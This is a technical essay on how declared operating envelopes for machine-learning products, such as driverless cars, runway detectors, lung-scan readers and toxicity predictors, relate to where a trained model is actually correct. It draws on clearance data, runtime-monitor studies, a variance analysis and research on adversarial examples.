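# Declared operating envelopes and where a learned model is actually competent

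## What an operating envelope says about a learned model

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a maker says its machine works. An aircraft's envelope covers altitude and speed, and an electric motor's is printed on a metal plate. Makers now write envelopes for machine-learning products too, such as a driverless car limited to dry or lightly wet roads, a scan reader limited to four brands of scanner, and a toxicity predictor limited to certain classes of chemical. A declared envelope states the conditions in words or ranges that a person can check. Each property it mentions, such as weather or scanner brand, is called an attribute.

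Engineers work out how a motor will behave before they build it, whereas the makers of a learned model train it on examples and then test it to find out what it does. This difference affects how much a declared operating envelope can mean.

### Learning from labelled examples

Synapse Lung Nodule AI is a Fujifilm program that marks nodules in chest CT scans. Nodules are small spots of denser tissue that may be early cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the program for sale in May 2026. The model's input for each case is one scan, a stack of cross-sections that are each typically a grid of 512 by 512 brightness values. A scan with a few hundred cross-sections contains tens of millions of these values. The model outputs boxes around suspected nodules.

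According to the clearance summary, FDA (2026), Fujifilm trained a convolutional neural network on chest scans to find nodules. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, often millions. In the usual procedure, experts first mark the nodules in the training scans. A computer runs a scan through the network, compares the boxes the network produces with the experts' marks, and calculates the loss, a single score for how far apart they are. It then shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next scan. After many rounds, the boxes agree with the marks on most of the training scans. The result is a sort of rule for what a nodule looks like, but no programmer wrote it, and nobody can simply read it off because it is spread across all those numbers.

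A model's accuracy on its training scans proves little, because a large network can nearly memorise them. Developers therefore keep a separate set of labelled cases, the test set, out of training and use it to measure the error rate, which is the share of wrong answers. Fujifilm's test set held 300 exams from three regions of the United States, 100 with at least one nodule and 200 without. Three chest radiologists decided the right answer for each exam by majority. The program found 78.3% of the nodules (95% confidence interval 71.0% to 84.8%) and made an average of 0.76 false marks per exam. It is meant to assist radiologists, and fifteen of them read the exams with and without it. A standard score for telling exams with nodules from exams without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.768 without the program to 0.835 with it.

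All these figures are averages over a particular distribution of cases, meaning which cases can turn up and how often. If P(x) is the share of case x in the distribution and e(x) is the chance that the model gets x wrong, the error rate is the sum of P(x) · e(x) over all cases. A test estimates that sum, but not e(x) for any one patient. A program that misses a random fifth of nodules regardless of location could score 78.3%, and so could one that finds nearly every nodule in open lung but misses most of those against the chest wall.

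The sum also changes when P changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model errs on 2% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. Its error rate is 2.9% where one case in twenty is rare, but 11% in a clinic where half are. A change between the mix of cases in training or testing and the mix in use is called a distribution shift. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. Training makes the problem worse, since it tends to lower average error by doing less well on rare cases.

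### Three declared envelopes

**Vehicles and aircraft.** Engineers of driverless cars call the envelope an operational design domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) follows the standards body SAE International in defining it as the operating conditions for which a driving system was specifically designed, including limits of place, time of day, environment and traffic. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that Europe's aviation regulator uses nearly the same wording for learned components. Shakeri gives an example with three statements: motorways only, no pedestrians, and speeds up to 60 km/h. Each statement restricts one attribute (road type, presence of a pedestrian, speed), and the envelope is the set of all situations that satisfy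 all three. Attributes not listed, such as the height of the sun or the condition of the lane paint, may take any value.

California law requires such a statement. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, issued by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a manufacturer must identify the domain and certify that its vehicles are designed not to drive themselves outside it. Most manufacturers must also have driven at least 50,000 test miles throughout that domain before they first apply. The California DMV (2026) publicly lists Nuro's approved domain as two counties, at any hour, at 25 to 35 miles per hour, in up to light rain and moderate fog. Mercedes-Benz may use certain freeways and highways, in daytime, at up to 40 miles per hour, in "sufficient" weather, which excludes heavy fog, heavy smoke and snowstorms. The DMV's announcement of the Mercedes permit also rules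 out any weather found to affect the system's performance. This condition is circular because it defines unsuitable weather by its effect on the system, and a driver cannot check it by looking at the sky.

Waymo's entry had few restrictions left in the 2025 edition of the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*. It covered driving at all hours, at all speeds, and in all rain and fog, within named cities and counties. An envelope that wide still limits where the cars can drive, but it can't be used to tell which conditions they handle worst.

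For aircraft the limits can be much more exact. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents about 110,000 computer-generated pictures for models that find the runway during a landing. The envelope runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold and up to 3 degrees to either side, with a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. The aircraft may bank up to 30 degrees far out, but only 10 in the last two and a half kilometres. The runway must have the painted stripes known as a piano, and the weather must be ideal. Half of the airports went into the training set and half into the test set, so that no model could score well by having seen the same runway before. The weather is limited because some of the image generators cannot draw night or bad weather, and the team wanted pictures it could compare across all of them. Rain is therefore outside the envelope whether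 or not detectors fail in it. The whole envelope is described by a handful of ranges and two further conditions, although each picture has about a million pixels.

**Medical image readers.** Fujifilm's envelope for its lung program covers people in lung cancer screening, scanned without contrast dye, with both lungs in view, in slices thinner than 3 mm, on machines from Canon, GE, Philips or Siemens. The test set included exams from all four makers, but not many from each. Canon machines produced 46 exams, of which 13 showed a nodule. The reported sensitivity pools all four makers. If the program had detected nodules in, say, ten of those 13 exams, the 95% interval for its sensitivity on Canon scans alone would have run from 46% to 95%. The claim that the program works on Canon scanners therefore rests mostly on the assumption that Canon scans resemble the others.

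Makers can widen such a list by testing. DeepHealth's Saige-Dx reads screening mammograms, and in June 2026 the agency cleared a version that also accepts images from Siemens machines. The evidence, described in a separate clearance summary, FDA (2026), was a set of 2,425 mammograms, 509 of them from Siemens machines. DeepHealth mainly had to show that the program did no worse on the set with the Siemens cases than without them. Because those cases made up only about a fifth of the total, a drop in performance confined to them would look much smaller in the pooled score. The company also examined each manufacturer separately, as a secondary analysis, and found similar performance. Some envelopes include the limits of the testing. The FDA papers for a chest X-ray program that looks for spine fractures include a warning that its test covered only upright patients, and that results may differ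 for patients lying on their backs.

Some toxicity models predict from a molecule's structure whether a substance will, for instance, cause mutations in bacteria. The operating envelope of such a model is called its applicability domain, and every model should have one under the OECD's 2004 validation principles. A typical domain might cover organic compounds within a certain range of molecular weight and fat solubility, excluding metals and mixtures, and built from chemical groups that occur in the training set. A carmaker can choose the roads first and collect data to suit them, but a toxicologist often starts with whatever compounds laboratories have already tested and then writes the envelope to describe them.

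### Why a rating works for a motor

An industrial motor might be rated for surroundings of up to 40 °C. The engineers who set that limit knew that current heats the copper windings in proportion to its square, that the motor sheds heat more easily in cool air, and that the insulation on the wire ages roughly twice as fast for every ten degrees of warming. From this they can calculate how hot the windings get at full load on a 40 °C day. One test under those conditions also covers milder ones, because a lighter load and cooler air can only make the windings cooler. Severe cold has a separate limit because it stiffens the grease in the bearings. A cheap heat sensor in the windings cuts the power if they get too hot.

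The rating works because it is stated in terms of what destroys the part. A known law predicts what happens at the points nobody tested, and a simple instrument shows when the motor has left the range.

Engineered envelopes can be wrong. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The specification for a take-off component stops at Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. Someone missed a requirement, and once the mistake is found, engineers can correct it by raising the limit to 0.5. Another limit in the example comes from a lack of data. The specification extends to 1,300 feet below sea level, but the learned model inside the component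 may operate only from sea level up. Nothing changes physically for an aircraft at sea level; the limit is there because there is too little take-off data from lower altitudes to train the model.

### What a learned model lacks

Both kinds of limit can apply to a single car. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* gives the examples of water or ice on the road, which lengthens the stopping distance, and bright sun at a low angle, which may make the cameras work poorly. An engineer can calculate the first effect from friction and speed, but has no comparable formula for predicting from the sun's angle which pedestrians a network will miss.

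In a learned model, data take the place of physical law. According to the National Academies' report, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which a case between two training cases gets an answer between theirs. Physics makes motor windings behave this way, but for a network smoothness is an assumption, and the report warns that some learning algorithms have trouble meeting it. A lung program that does well on 1 mm and 2.5 mm slices will probably do well on 2 mm slices, but the evidence for that is experience with similar programs.

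The listed attributes are also a step removed from whatever causes the mistakes. Heat directly ruins insulation, whereas a network misses a nodule because of some pattern among the tens of millions of numbers in a scan. The scanner's brand is at best a rough guide to which patterns will occur. Scans that share the same value on every listed attribute form a group called a cell, but patients within a cell still differ in old scars, body size and how still they held their breath. The network may even rely on a shortcut, as did a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow behind the bears.

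The instrument needed to check an envelope depends on the attribute. A scan's own file normally records the scanner's maker and the slice thickness, and a clock and a satellite receiver are enough to check "daytime" and "freeway". Fog is harder to check because a car may need a camera and a second learned model to recognise it, and, as the National Academies' report points out, that model's errors then become errors in the check. Dario and colleagues describe the same divide in safety engineering. Conventional monitors do well if engineers can measure the system's state and write down its hazards, but for a task such as vision there is often no simpler method to check the network against. They add that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because nobody can specify the operating domain in full. That makes it slightly odd to ask those engineers for a written envelope afterwards. Even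 a perfect check of every listed attribute would show only that a case lies inside the envelope, and no instrument measures whether the model is about to be right.

How much of this applies depends on the use. A warehouse robot works in fairly predictable surroundings, so a short description of them may leave little out. City streets are much less predictable, and a description of that length would probably omit a lot.

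A trained model's competence region is the set of inputs on which it answers correctly, or with an error below some chosen limit. A declared envelope also defines a set of inputs, using a few properties that people can easily name. Can anyone choose conditions that make the two sets coincide, or at least keep the envelope inside the competence region? If no list of manageable length can do this, what can a hospital, a regulator or a passenger still conclude from the envelope?

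## Declared conditions, training data and correct answers mark out three different regions

A third set, the covered region, helps show how far a declared envelope and a competence region overlap. It contains the inputs that resemble the training data. Makers typically write down the conditions, collect or generate examples that meet them, and train the model on those examples, hoping it will be right wherever the conditions hold. The model can still be wrong under those conditions, either because the data do not cover the whole envelope or because it makes errors even where data are plentiful.

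### Defining the regions

For a network that finds the runway in images from a camera in an aircraft's nose, the declared envelope is the set of all images the camera could take while the stated conditions hold. These conditions mostly describe the flight, but the network receives only pixels, so someone has to translate the conditions into properties of the images. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a runway detector. Camera geometry turns the aircraft's permitted positions and angles into the places and shapes in which a runway can appear. Weather translates less precisely, into ranges of brightness and contrast. A person must be able to understand every parameter, which keeps the envelope checkable but limits how finely anyone can define it.

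The conditions in that envelope came from several sources, but none was based on where a trained detector had failed. The approach path came from aeronautical standards. The team then excluded pictures with more than one candidate runway, because a plain object detector cannot tell which one the aircraft should land on. The image generator's limits ruled out night and bad weather, as in LARD 2.0.

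The covered region has no sharp edge. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that only the training examples certainly belong to it. When they brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and there is no obvious step at which the pictures stop resembling the training set. European aviation guidance nevertheless requires an applicant to demonstrate complete coverage of the declared domain, with no critical gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). Meeting that requirement would put the envelope inside the covered region, but the model could still give wrong answers there.

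For the competence region, Guérin and colleagues give an exact definition under the name "model scope":

D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here X is the set of all possible inputs, f(x) is the model's answer to input x, and Ω(x) is the true answer. When the answer is a number or a box drawn on a picture, f(x) has to be within an error limit of Ω(x) instead of exactly equal to it. A stricter limit gives a smaller region where the same model counts as correct.

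Another version applies to groups of inputs and counts a group as acceptable if the model's accuracy on it stays above a chosen level. Anyone writing an envelope needs something like this, since a condition such as "daylight" covers many cases. But it is a weaker property, because a group's accuracy does not show which cases the model gets wrong.

Nobody can map D_f completely, because that would take the true answer to every possible input. Researchers therefore use substitutes they can compute. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) defines a "competence region" as the inputs that score below a threshold on some measure of unfamiliarity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) classes an image as out of scope if the network has not picked up enough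 task-relevant features, such as runway edges and threshold markings. These sets can differ from D_f. If a network located a runway by the colour of the surrounding fields, the image would be in scope under Guérin's definition, because the answer is right, but might well be out of scope under Valentin's.

### The competence region moves when the model is retrained

A declared envelope can stay the same for years while the maker replaces the model it covers. The competence region is specific to one trained model, so a network with different weights will generally have a different region.

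Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how much a model's answers in chemistry change when its training sample changes. For each of nine datasets, they trained ten networks, each on its own random sample of the same training examples. They drew the samples with replacement, so some examples were repeated and others left out. Between two such networks, accuracy on a fixed test set differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but the networks gave different answers on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases.

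One of the datasets, AMES, records whether substances cause mutations in bacteria. The networks averaged 77.9% accuracy on it, and any two of them disagreed on 15.2% of the molecules. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one network is right whenever two disagree. So both were right on about 70% of the molecules, both were wrong on about 15%, and each was right alone on between 7% and 8%. Roughly a tenth of one network's competence region, as measured on the test molecules, therefore fell outside the other's, a difference that was almost undetectable from the accuracy figures.

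This is a fairly large change, as two such samples share only about 40% of the training examples. An update that adds a few new examples to an old training set might move the region less, but the new model will usually still get some cases wrong that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these "negative flips". Because of them, some of what a user has learned about where a product works can stop being true after an update, even if the new version is more accurate overall.

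### How the regions can overlap

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the mismatches with a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the envelope. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training pictures is inside the envelope but poorly covered. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is in the training data, because the training settings with the best overall score happened to give poor results on that sign.

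An input can be inside or outside each of the three regions, which makes eight combinations. The table extends the traffic-sign example to all of them. In this example, the declared envelope is European signs in daylight, but the training set accidentally includes some pictures taken at dusk.

| In the declared envelope? | Resembles the training data? | Right answer? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
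| Yes | Yes | Yes | A common European sign at noon, read correctly |
| Yes | Yes | No | A sign with many training pictures that the network never learned |
| Yes | No | Yes | A rare sign, read correctly because it looks like a common one |
| Yes | No | No | A rare sign, misread |
| No | Yes | Yes | A common sign at dusk, read correctly |
| No | Yes | No | A common sign at dusk, misread |
| No | No | Yes | A Chinese stop sign, also a red octagon, read correctly |
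| No | No | No | A Chinese sign with no European counterpart, misread |

Failures inside the envelope are dangerous because the maker has told people that they may rely on the system there. Keeping the system off outside the envelope when it would have worked is merely wasteful. Guérin and colleagues make the same distinction for components that reject unfamiliar inputs. Accepting a wrong answer reduces safety, while rejecting a right one reduces availability, meaning readiness to do the job. But a refusal can also be dangerous, depending on what happens next. A landing aid that switches itself off 300 metres before the runway gives the pilot a sudden problem, even if the refusal was unnecessary.

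The runway experiments by Bougacha and colleagues show both mismatches. They trained one detector only on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane. It did well on X-Plane test pictures and poorly on pictures from the four other image sources, although the permitted flight positions, runway markings and weather were the same for all five. The envelope did not list the source of the imagery, so these failures were inside it. The researchers trained another detector to mark only the runways for which the aircraft was within the permitted approach. In testing, it also found 4,632 of 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was somewhat outside those limits.

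Plentiful training data do not rule out errors either. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures it had been trained on.

### All three regions measured on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues built a separate check for each region and tested them all on the same detector. They used the original version of the runway dataset described in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). The core of the declared envelope is a landing cone defined by six ranges. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its nose must point between level and 8 degrees down, and it may bank or turn away from the runway's heading by at most 10 degrees. The runway must also have its standard markings, be the only candidate,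 and be fully visible in clear daylight.

Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training pictures (64%) lie inside the cone, even though the dataset was built around it. The likely reason is that Ducoffe and colleagues generated the flight positions by adding bell-shaped random noise to the middle of each range, which pushes some values outside their range. Each picture has to satisfy six ranges, so if each value strayed outside its range just 7% of the time, independently of the others, about 35% of the pictures would break at least one limit.

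Dario and colleagues removed the 4,344 stray pictures. They then took YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector already trained on other images, and trained it further on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways, keeping 1,458 pictures of five other runways for tuning. The test set had 2,212 pictures of 79 more runways, with one runway in each picture, and included positions outside the cone. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. The usual limit is 50%, so some of the errors are boxes in roughly the right place. A picture counted as an error if the model missed the runway or predicted an extra box.

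By that standard the detector erred on 20.2% of the test pictures. (The paper also gives the share of runways found as 78.1%, which would imply at least 21.9% errors. The two figures do not quite agree, but the gap is small.)

The envelope monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the six ranges of the cone. The covered-region monitor measures four simple properties of the picture (brightness, saturation, edge content, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and rejects the picture if any of them is extreme compared with the training set. The competence monitor compares the numbers in the detector's last layer before the final answer with those recorded for correct detections in training.

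The first two columns of figures below come from the study and are shares of all test pictures. The last two are calculated from its results by division.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Right answers rejected | Error rate among rejected pictures | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 20% |
| Covered region | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 20% |
| Competence | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% | 18% |
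| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% | 18% |

The envelope monitor rejected 20.5% of the test pictures (4.6% errors and 15.9% correct), so the detector's error rate on rejected pictures was 4.6 / 20.5, or about 22%. The monitor accepted the other 79.5%, including errors that made up 15.6% of the whole test set, so the error rate on accepted pictures was 15.6 / 79.5, or about 20%. Knowing that the aircraft was inside the cone was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the detector would be right. With only about 450 rejected pictures, a difference of under three points could easily be chance.

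About three-quarters of the detector's errors were on pictures from inside the cone. The detector was right on more than three-quarters of the pictures from outside the cone, although its runway training had used only pictures from inside.

The result suggests that the detector's competence did not end, or even drop much, at the limits the engineers had set. It doesn't show that the detector works from anywhere, because most of the pictures outside those limits were probably not far outside, and a runway seen at 11 degrees of bank looks much like one seen at 10.

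The competence monitor did better. About 38% of the pictures it rejected were pictures the model had got wrong, nearly twice the overall error rate, and it rejected less than half as many correct answers as either of the other monitors. But it still missed four out of five errors. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors while rejecting 41% of all pictures. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors cover different threats and complement each other, but conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical systems.

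### The same detector on corrupted pictures

For a second test, the team damaged the 2,212 pictures with artificial fog, excess brightness, two kinds of blur, and random pixel noise, each at three strengths. The flight data stayed the same, so the envelope monitor could not detect the damage, and the team tested only the other two monitors.

The covered-region monitor reacted strongly, often rejecting nearly every picture. Under the lightest noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of the test set. The monitor caught all of those errors, but it also rejected pictures the detector had got right, which made up another 67.9% of the test set, so almost none were accepted. The monitor was much less sensitive to one of the blurs. At medium strength, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of the pictures, and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of all pictures.

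The competence monitor did badly under noise. At the strongest noise level, the detector erred on 81.6% of the pictures, but only about 36% of the pictures the monitor rejected were ones the detector got wrong, so rejecting pictures at random would have worked better. This may be because the monitor inspects the boxes the detector draws, and if the detector misses the runway, there may be no box to inspect.

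The declared envelope excludes fog and does not mention camera noise, yet in this test the detector coped fairly well with fog and very badly with noise. The thickest fog raised the error rate from 20.2% to 29.3%, while the strongest noise raised it to 81.6%. However, the fog and noise strengths are not on a common scale, and real fog might be harder than simulated fog.

The study is a limited test of declared envelopes. Its envelope monitor checked only flight geometry because the dataset has no weather records, and the undamaged pictures were all generated without bad weather. The 20% and 22% figures therefore don't measure how well a weather condition would separate right answers from wrong ones. All the pictures were synthetic, as the team left out the dataset's 103 frames from real landings because the detector had trained only on generated images. The study also tested only one small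 detector, and retraining it could change which pictures it gets wrong. A monitor that could recognise weather would have rejected the foggy pictures, even though the detector got at least 70% of them right, and would still have had no rule against the noisy ones.

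## When a list of attributes could match the competence region

The six flight limits in the runway study barely separated the detector's right answers from its wrong ones. Other limits, or extra attributes such as camera noise, might have separated them better. A short argument shows what must be true of any list of attributes for a declared envelope to match the competence region.

### Envelopes consist of whole cells

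Suppose a maker lists n attributes. Every input x then has a list of values

A(x) = (a₁(x), a₂(x), …, aₙ(x)),

for example (night, rain, motorway). To decide whether x is inside the envelope, a person looks only at A(x). The formal language of Shakeri joins statements about single attributes with "and" and "not", which is enough to allow or forbid any combination of values, including "everything except rain at night".

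If two inputs have the same values for every listed attribute, a declared envelope includes both or neither. If the attributes are road type, weather and time of day, and one picture of a motorway on a rainy night is inside the envelope, then all such pictures are. The inputs that share one set of values form a cell, and however the envelope is worded, it includes each cell entirely or not at all.

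The envelope E can equal the competence region D_f of the model f if and only if correctness never varies within a cell. If E equals D_f, then two inputs from the same cell are either both in D_f or both outside it, so the model is right on the entire cell or wrong on the entire cell. Conversely, if the model is right or wrong on each entire cell, the maker can match D_f by allowing only the cells where the model is right.

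An envelope can be safe without matching the competence region exactly. For E to lie inside D_f, every cell in E must be free of errors, but the excluded cells can be mixed. The largest such envelope is the union of all error-free cells. If every cell contains at least one error, that union is empty, and there are no conditions under which the maker can truthfully promise that the model is always right.

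Adding an attribute splits cells, which can separate an error-free part from the rest of a mixed cell and never makes the match worse. But twenty yes/no attributes produce 1,048,576 cells. At the extreme, with one input per cell, any region can be described by listing its members. Some methods search for attributes that divide mixed cells well, but a person must still be able to check those attributes.

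### Attributes that predict little can still cut the error rate

Most users can live with some errors, so the average matters too. Let Z be 1 if the model gets a case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let cell c make up a share p_c of all cases and have error rate e_c, and let e be the overall error rate. For any case in cell c,

Z − e = (Z − e_c) + (e_c − e).

Square both sides and average over all cases. The cross term vanishes, because Z − e_c averages to zero within each cell, which leaves

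Var(Z) = Σ p_c (e_c − e)² + Σ p_c e_c (1 − e_c).

The left side is the error variance, which equals e(1 − e) for answers that are simply right or wrong. On the right, the first sum is the variance between cells and the second is the variance within them. The attributes account for 100% of the error variance only if every e_c is 0 or 1, which is the condition for a perfect match again. (If Z measures the size of an error, the same split works, with the variance of Z inside the cell in place of e_c(1 − e_c).)

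Take an invented model with two attributes and four equally common cells.

| Cell | Error rate | (e_c − e)² | e_c(1 − e_c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.0099 |
| Day, rain | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.0291 |
| Night, dry | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.0291 |
| Night, rain | 13% | 0.0064 | 0.1131 |
| Average | 5% | 0.0022 | 0.0453 |

Time of day and weather explain 0.0022 of the total variance of 0.0475, or about 4.6%, so someone who knows both can hardly predict which individual cases the model will get wrong. Even on a rainy night, the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

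Yet the two attributes are useful. In 400 cases, 100 from each cell, the model makes 20 errors, 13 of them on rainy nights. If the maker excludes rainy nights, 7 errors remain in 300 cases, and the error rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. But this also removes a quarter of the system's use, including 87 cases the model got right.

So an envelope can more than halve the error rate even though its attributes explain almost none of the error variance. When errors are rare, most of the variance lies within cells almost regardless of which attributes the maker picks, so a low explained share is no reason to drop the envelope. But a lower error rate doesn't mean the envelope shows what the model can do. The 7 remaining errors all occur in permitted conditions, and the declaration gives no way to distinguish them from the 293 correct answers there.

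The runway detector's landing cone accounts for less than 0.1% of the error variance, and staying inside it lowers the error rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. Excluding a cell from an envelope lowers the error rate much only if the cell is common and the model does much worse there than elsewhere.

The 2.3% also depends on the mix of cases within each cell. "Day, rain" covers both drizzle and cloudbursts, so in a city with more cloudbursts the cell's error rate could be well above 3%, even though the attribute values are the same. Even if the mix is fixed, a maker needs enough test cases from a cell to put a statistical guarantee on its error rate.

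### Same conditions, different answers

The argument matters only if correctness varies within cells. It did in the runway study, where the strongest pixel noise must have changed the model's answer from right to wrong on at least 61% of the pictures without moving them out of their cells.

That noise was artificial, but *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) tested natural variation in video. The researchers took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four reviewers removed neighbouring frames that differed noticeably in motion, blur or background. The researchers then compared each classifier's accuracy on the chosen frames with its accuracy when a mistake on the chosen frame or any of its neighbours counted as a failure. The median drop was 16 percentage points on one of the two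 video collections and 10 on the other. One network trained further on video frames fell from 80.8% to 65.7%, so in about 15% of the videos it named the object correctly in the chosen frame and wrongly in a frame that looked nearly the same. Weather, place and time of day can't explain those errors. The measure is harsh, since it is based on the worst of about twenty frames, and the networks are old.

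Newer systems flicker too. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) examines SegEarth-OV, a model that labels each pixel in drone images. The study matched points on the ground between consecutive sampled frames, correcting for the drone's motion, and found that the label changed at about 26% of them. If a point has one true label, a change means at least one of the two labels was wrong, although matching errors may account for some of the changes. In a driving scene from *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025), a single-frame model missed a pedestrian in frames 7 and 9 of a five-frame stretch. Roadside plants partly hid the pedestrian from time to time. An envelope could mention plants, but it could hardly specify which leaves cover which part of a person at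 a given instant.

With medical scans, researchers can control the listed conditions more tightly. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 90 patients, all from Siemens machines with the same magnetic field strength. Each patient had one of two kinds of tumour, and the models had to say which, or answer "unsure". The researchers then showed them the same slices in reverse order. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, changed its answer for 5.6% of patients on one type of scan and 14.4% on the other. MedGemma-27B, which Google adapted for medicine, changed its answer for 23.9% and 48.9%. Some of these changes were from a wrong answer to "unsure", so the percentages overstate how often the changes affected whether the answer was correct.

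A hospital could fix the slice order and add it to the envelope. It would then have to do the same for the wording of the question, because a paraphrase changed GPT-5.4's answer for 5.6% and 8.9% of patients. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity in six large image models from OpenAI and Meta, tested with nine kinds of ordinary edits, such as compression and contrast changes. Someone could list each of these attributes, but people usually learn that an attribute belongs on the list by seeing the model fail.

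### Failures a tiny distance from successes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made them by holding the network fixed and adjusting the picture to raise the error. A change that people could barely see was enough, and the same altered picture could also fool a second network trained on different examples.

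Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute adversarial examples to the largely linear way networks add up their inputs (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). If a network computes a weighted sum of d pixel values, and every weight has size w, then changing each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εwd. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by only εw√d. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the calculated change moves the sum about 388 times (√150,528) as far as a typical random one. A model can therefore tolerate visible random noise and still fail on an invisible alteration.

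Even an untrained network may be vulnerable to small changes in its input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in convolutional networks with random weights, a change of roughly 1/√d of the picture's magnitude, where d is the number of input values, can usually flip the answer. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth internal functions. An untrained network has no competence to lose, so the theorem is about changed answers, not mistakes. Still, it suggests that the number of input values is a large part of the problem.

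Anyone would assign the original and the altered picture the same weather and road type, so both fall in the same cell, except in the trivial case where a picture lies exactly on the edge of a numerical range. The model is right about one and wrong about the other, so the cell is mixed. If every cell contains such a pair, only the empty envelope lies wholly inside the competence region.

This conclusion is strict because D_f is defined over all possible inputs, including ones that will never occur. Shankar and colleagues note that such carefully built alterations are unlikely to arise in nature, so they add almost nothing to the average error unless someone attacks the system. A maker could add "no tampering" to the envelope. That condition may be reasonable for a locked factory, but an operator can't check whether it holds by looking at the picture.

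Researchers have tried to remove the problem with adversarial training, which adds altered pictures to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models trained to resist such attacks. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, gets 93.6% of unaltered test pictures right. When an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, this falls to 75.28%. So for about 18% of the pictures, the model gets the original right, but a standard attack finds a slightly altered version that it gets wrong. A stronger attack might find more. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, so the protection also lowers accuracy on those pictures by about six points.

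The gap is similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four leading robust classifiers. The best scored 79.7% on unaltered pictures and 62.3% under attack with changes of up to 4 steps. They also asked whether resisting attacks had given the classifiers the same category boundaries as people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the classifiers confidently disagree, for instance over whether it showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels.

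The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each classifier predicted it about half the time. Each picture involved two of the four classifiers, and one had to match the person's choice while the other missed, so the average over the four had to be 50%. But a classifier with human-like boundaries would have scored far above the others, and none did. Seventeen other robust models that played no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another. People write envelopes in human categories, but even these models divide up pictures somewhat differently.

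### New cases seldom lie between old ones

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that for data such as pictures, new cases almost never fall in the gaps between training examples. This counts against a reply a maker might give, that training examples surround the cases the system will meet, so it only has to fill gaps. The motor's rating relied on similar reasoning.

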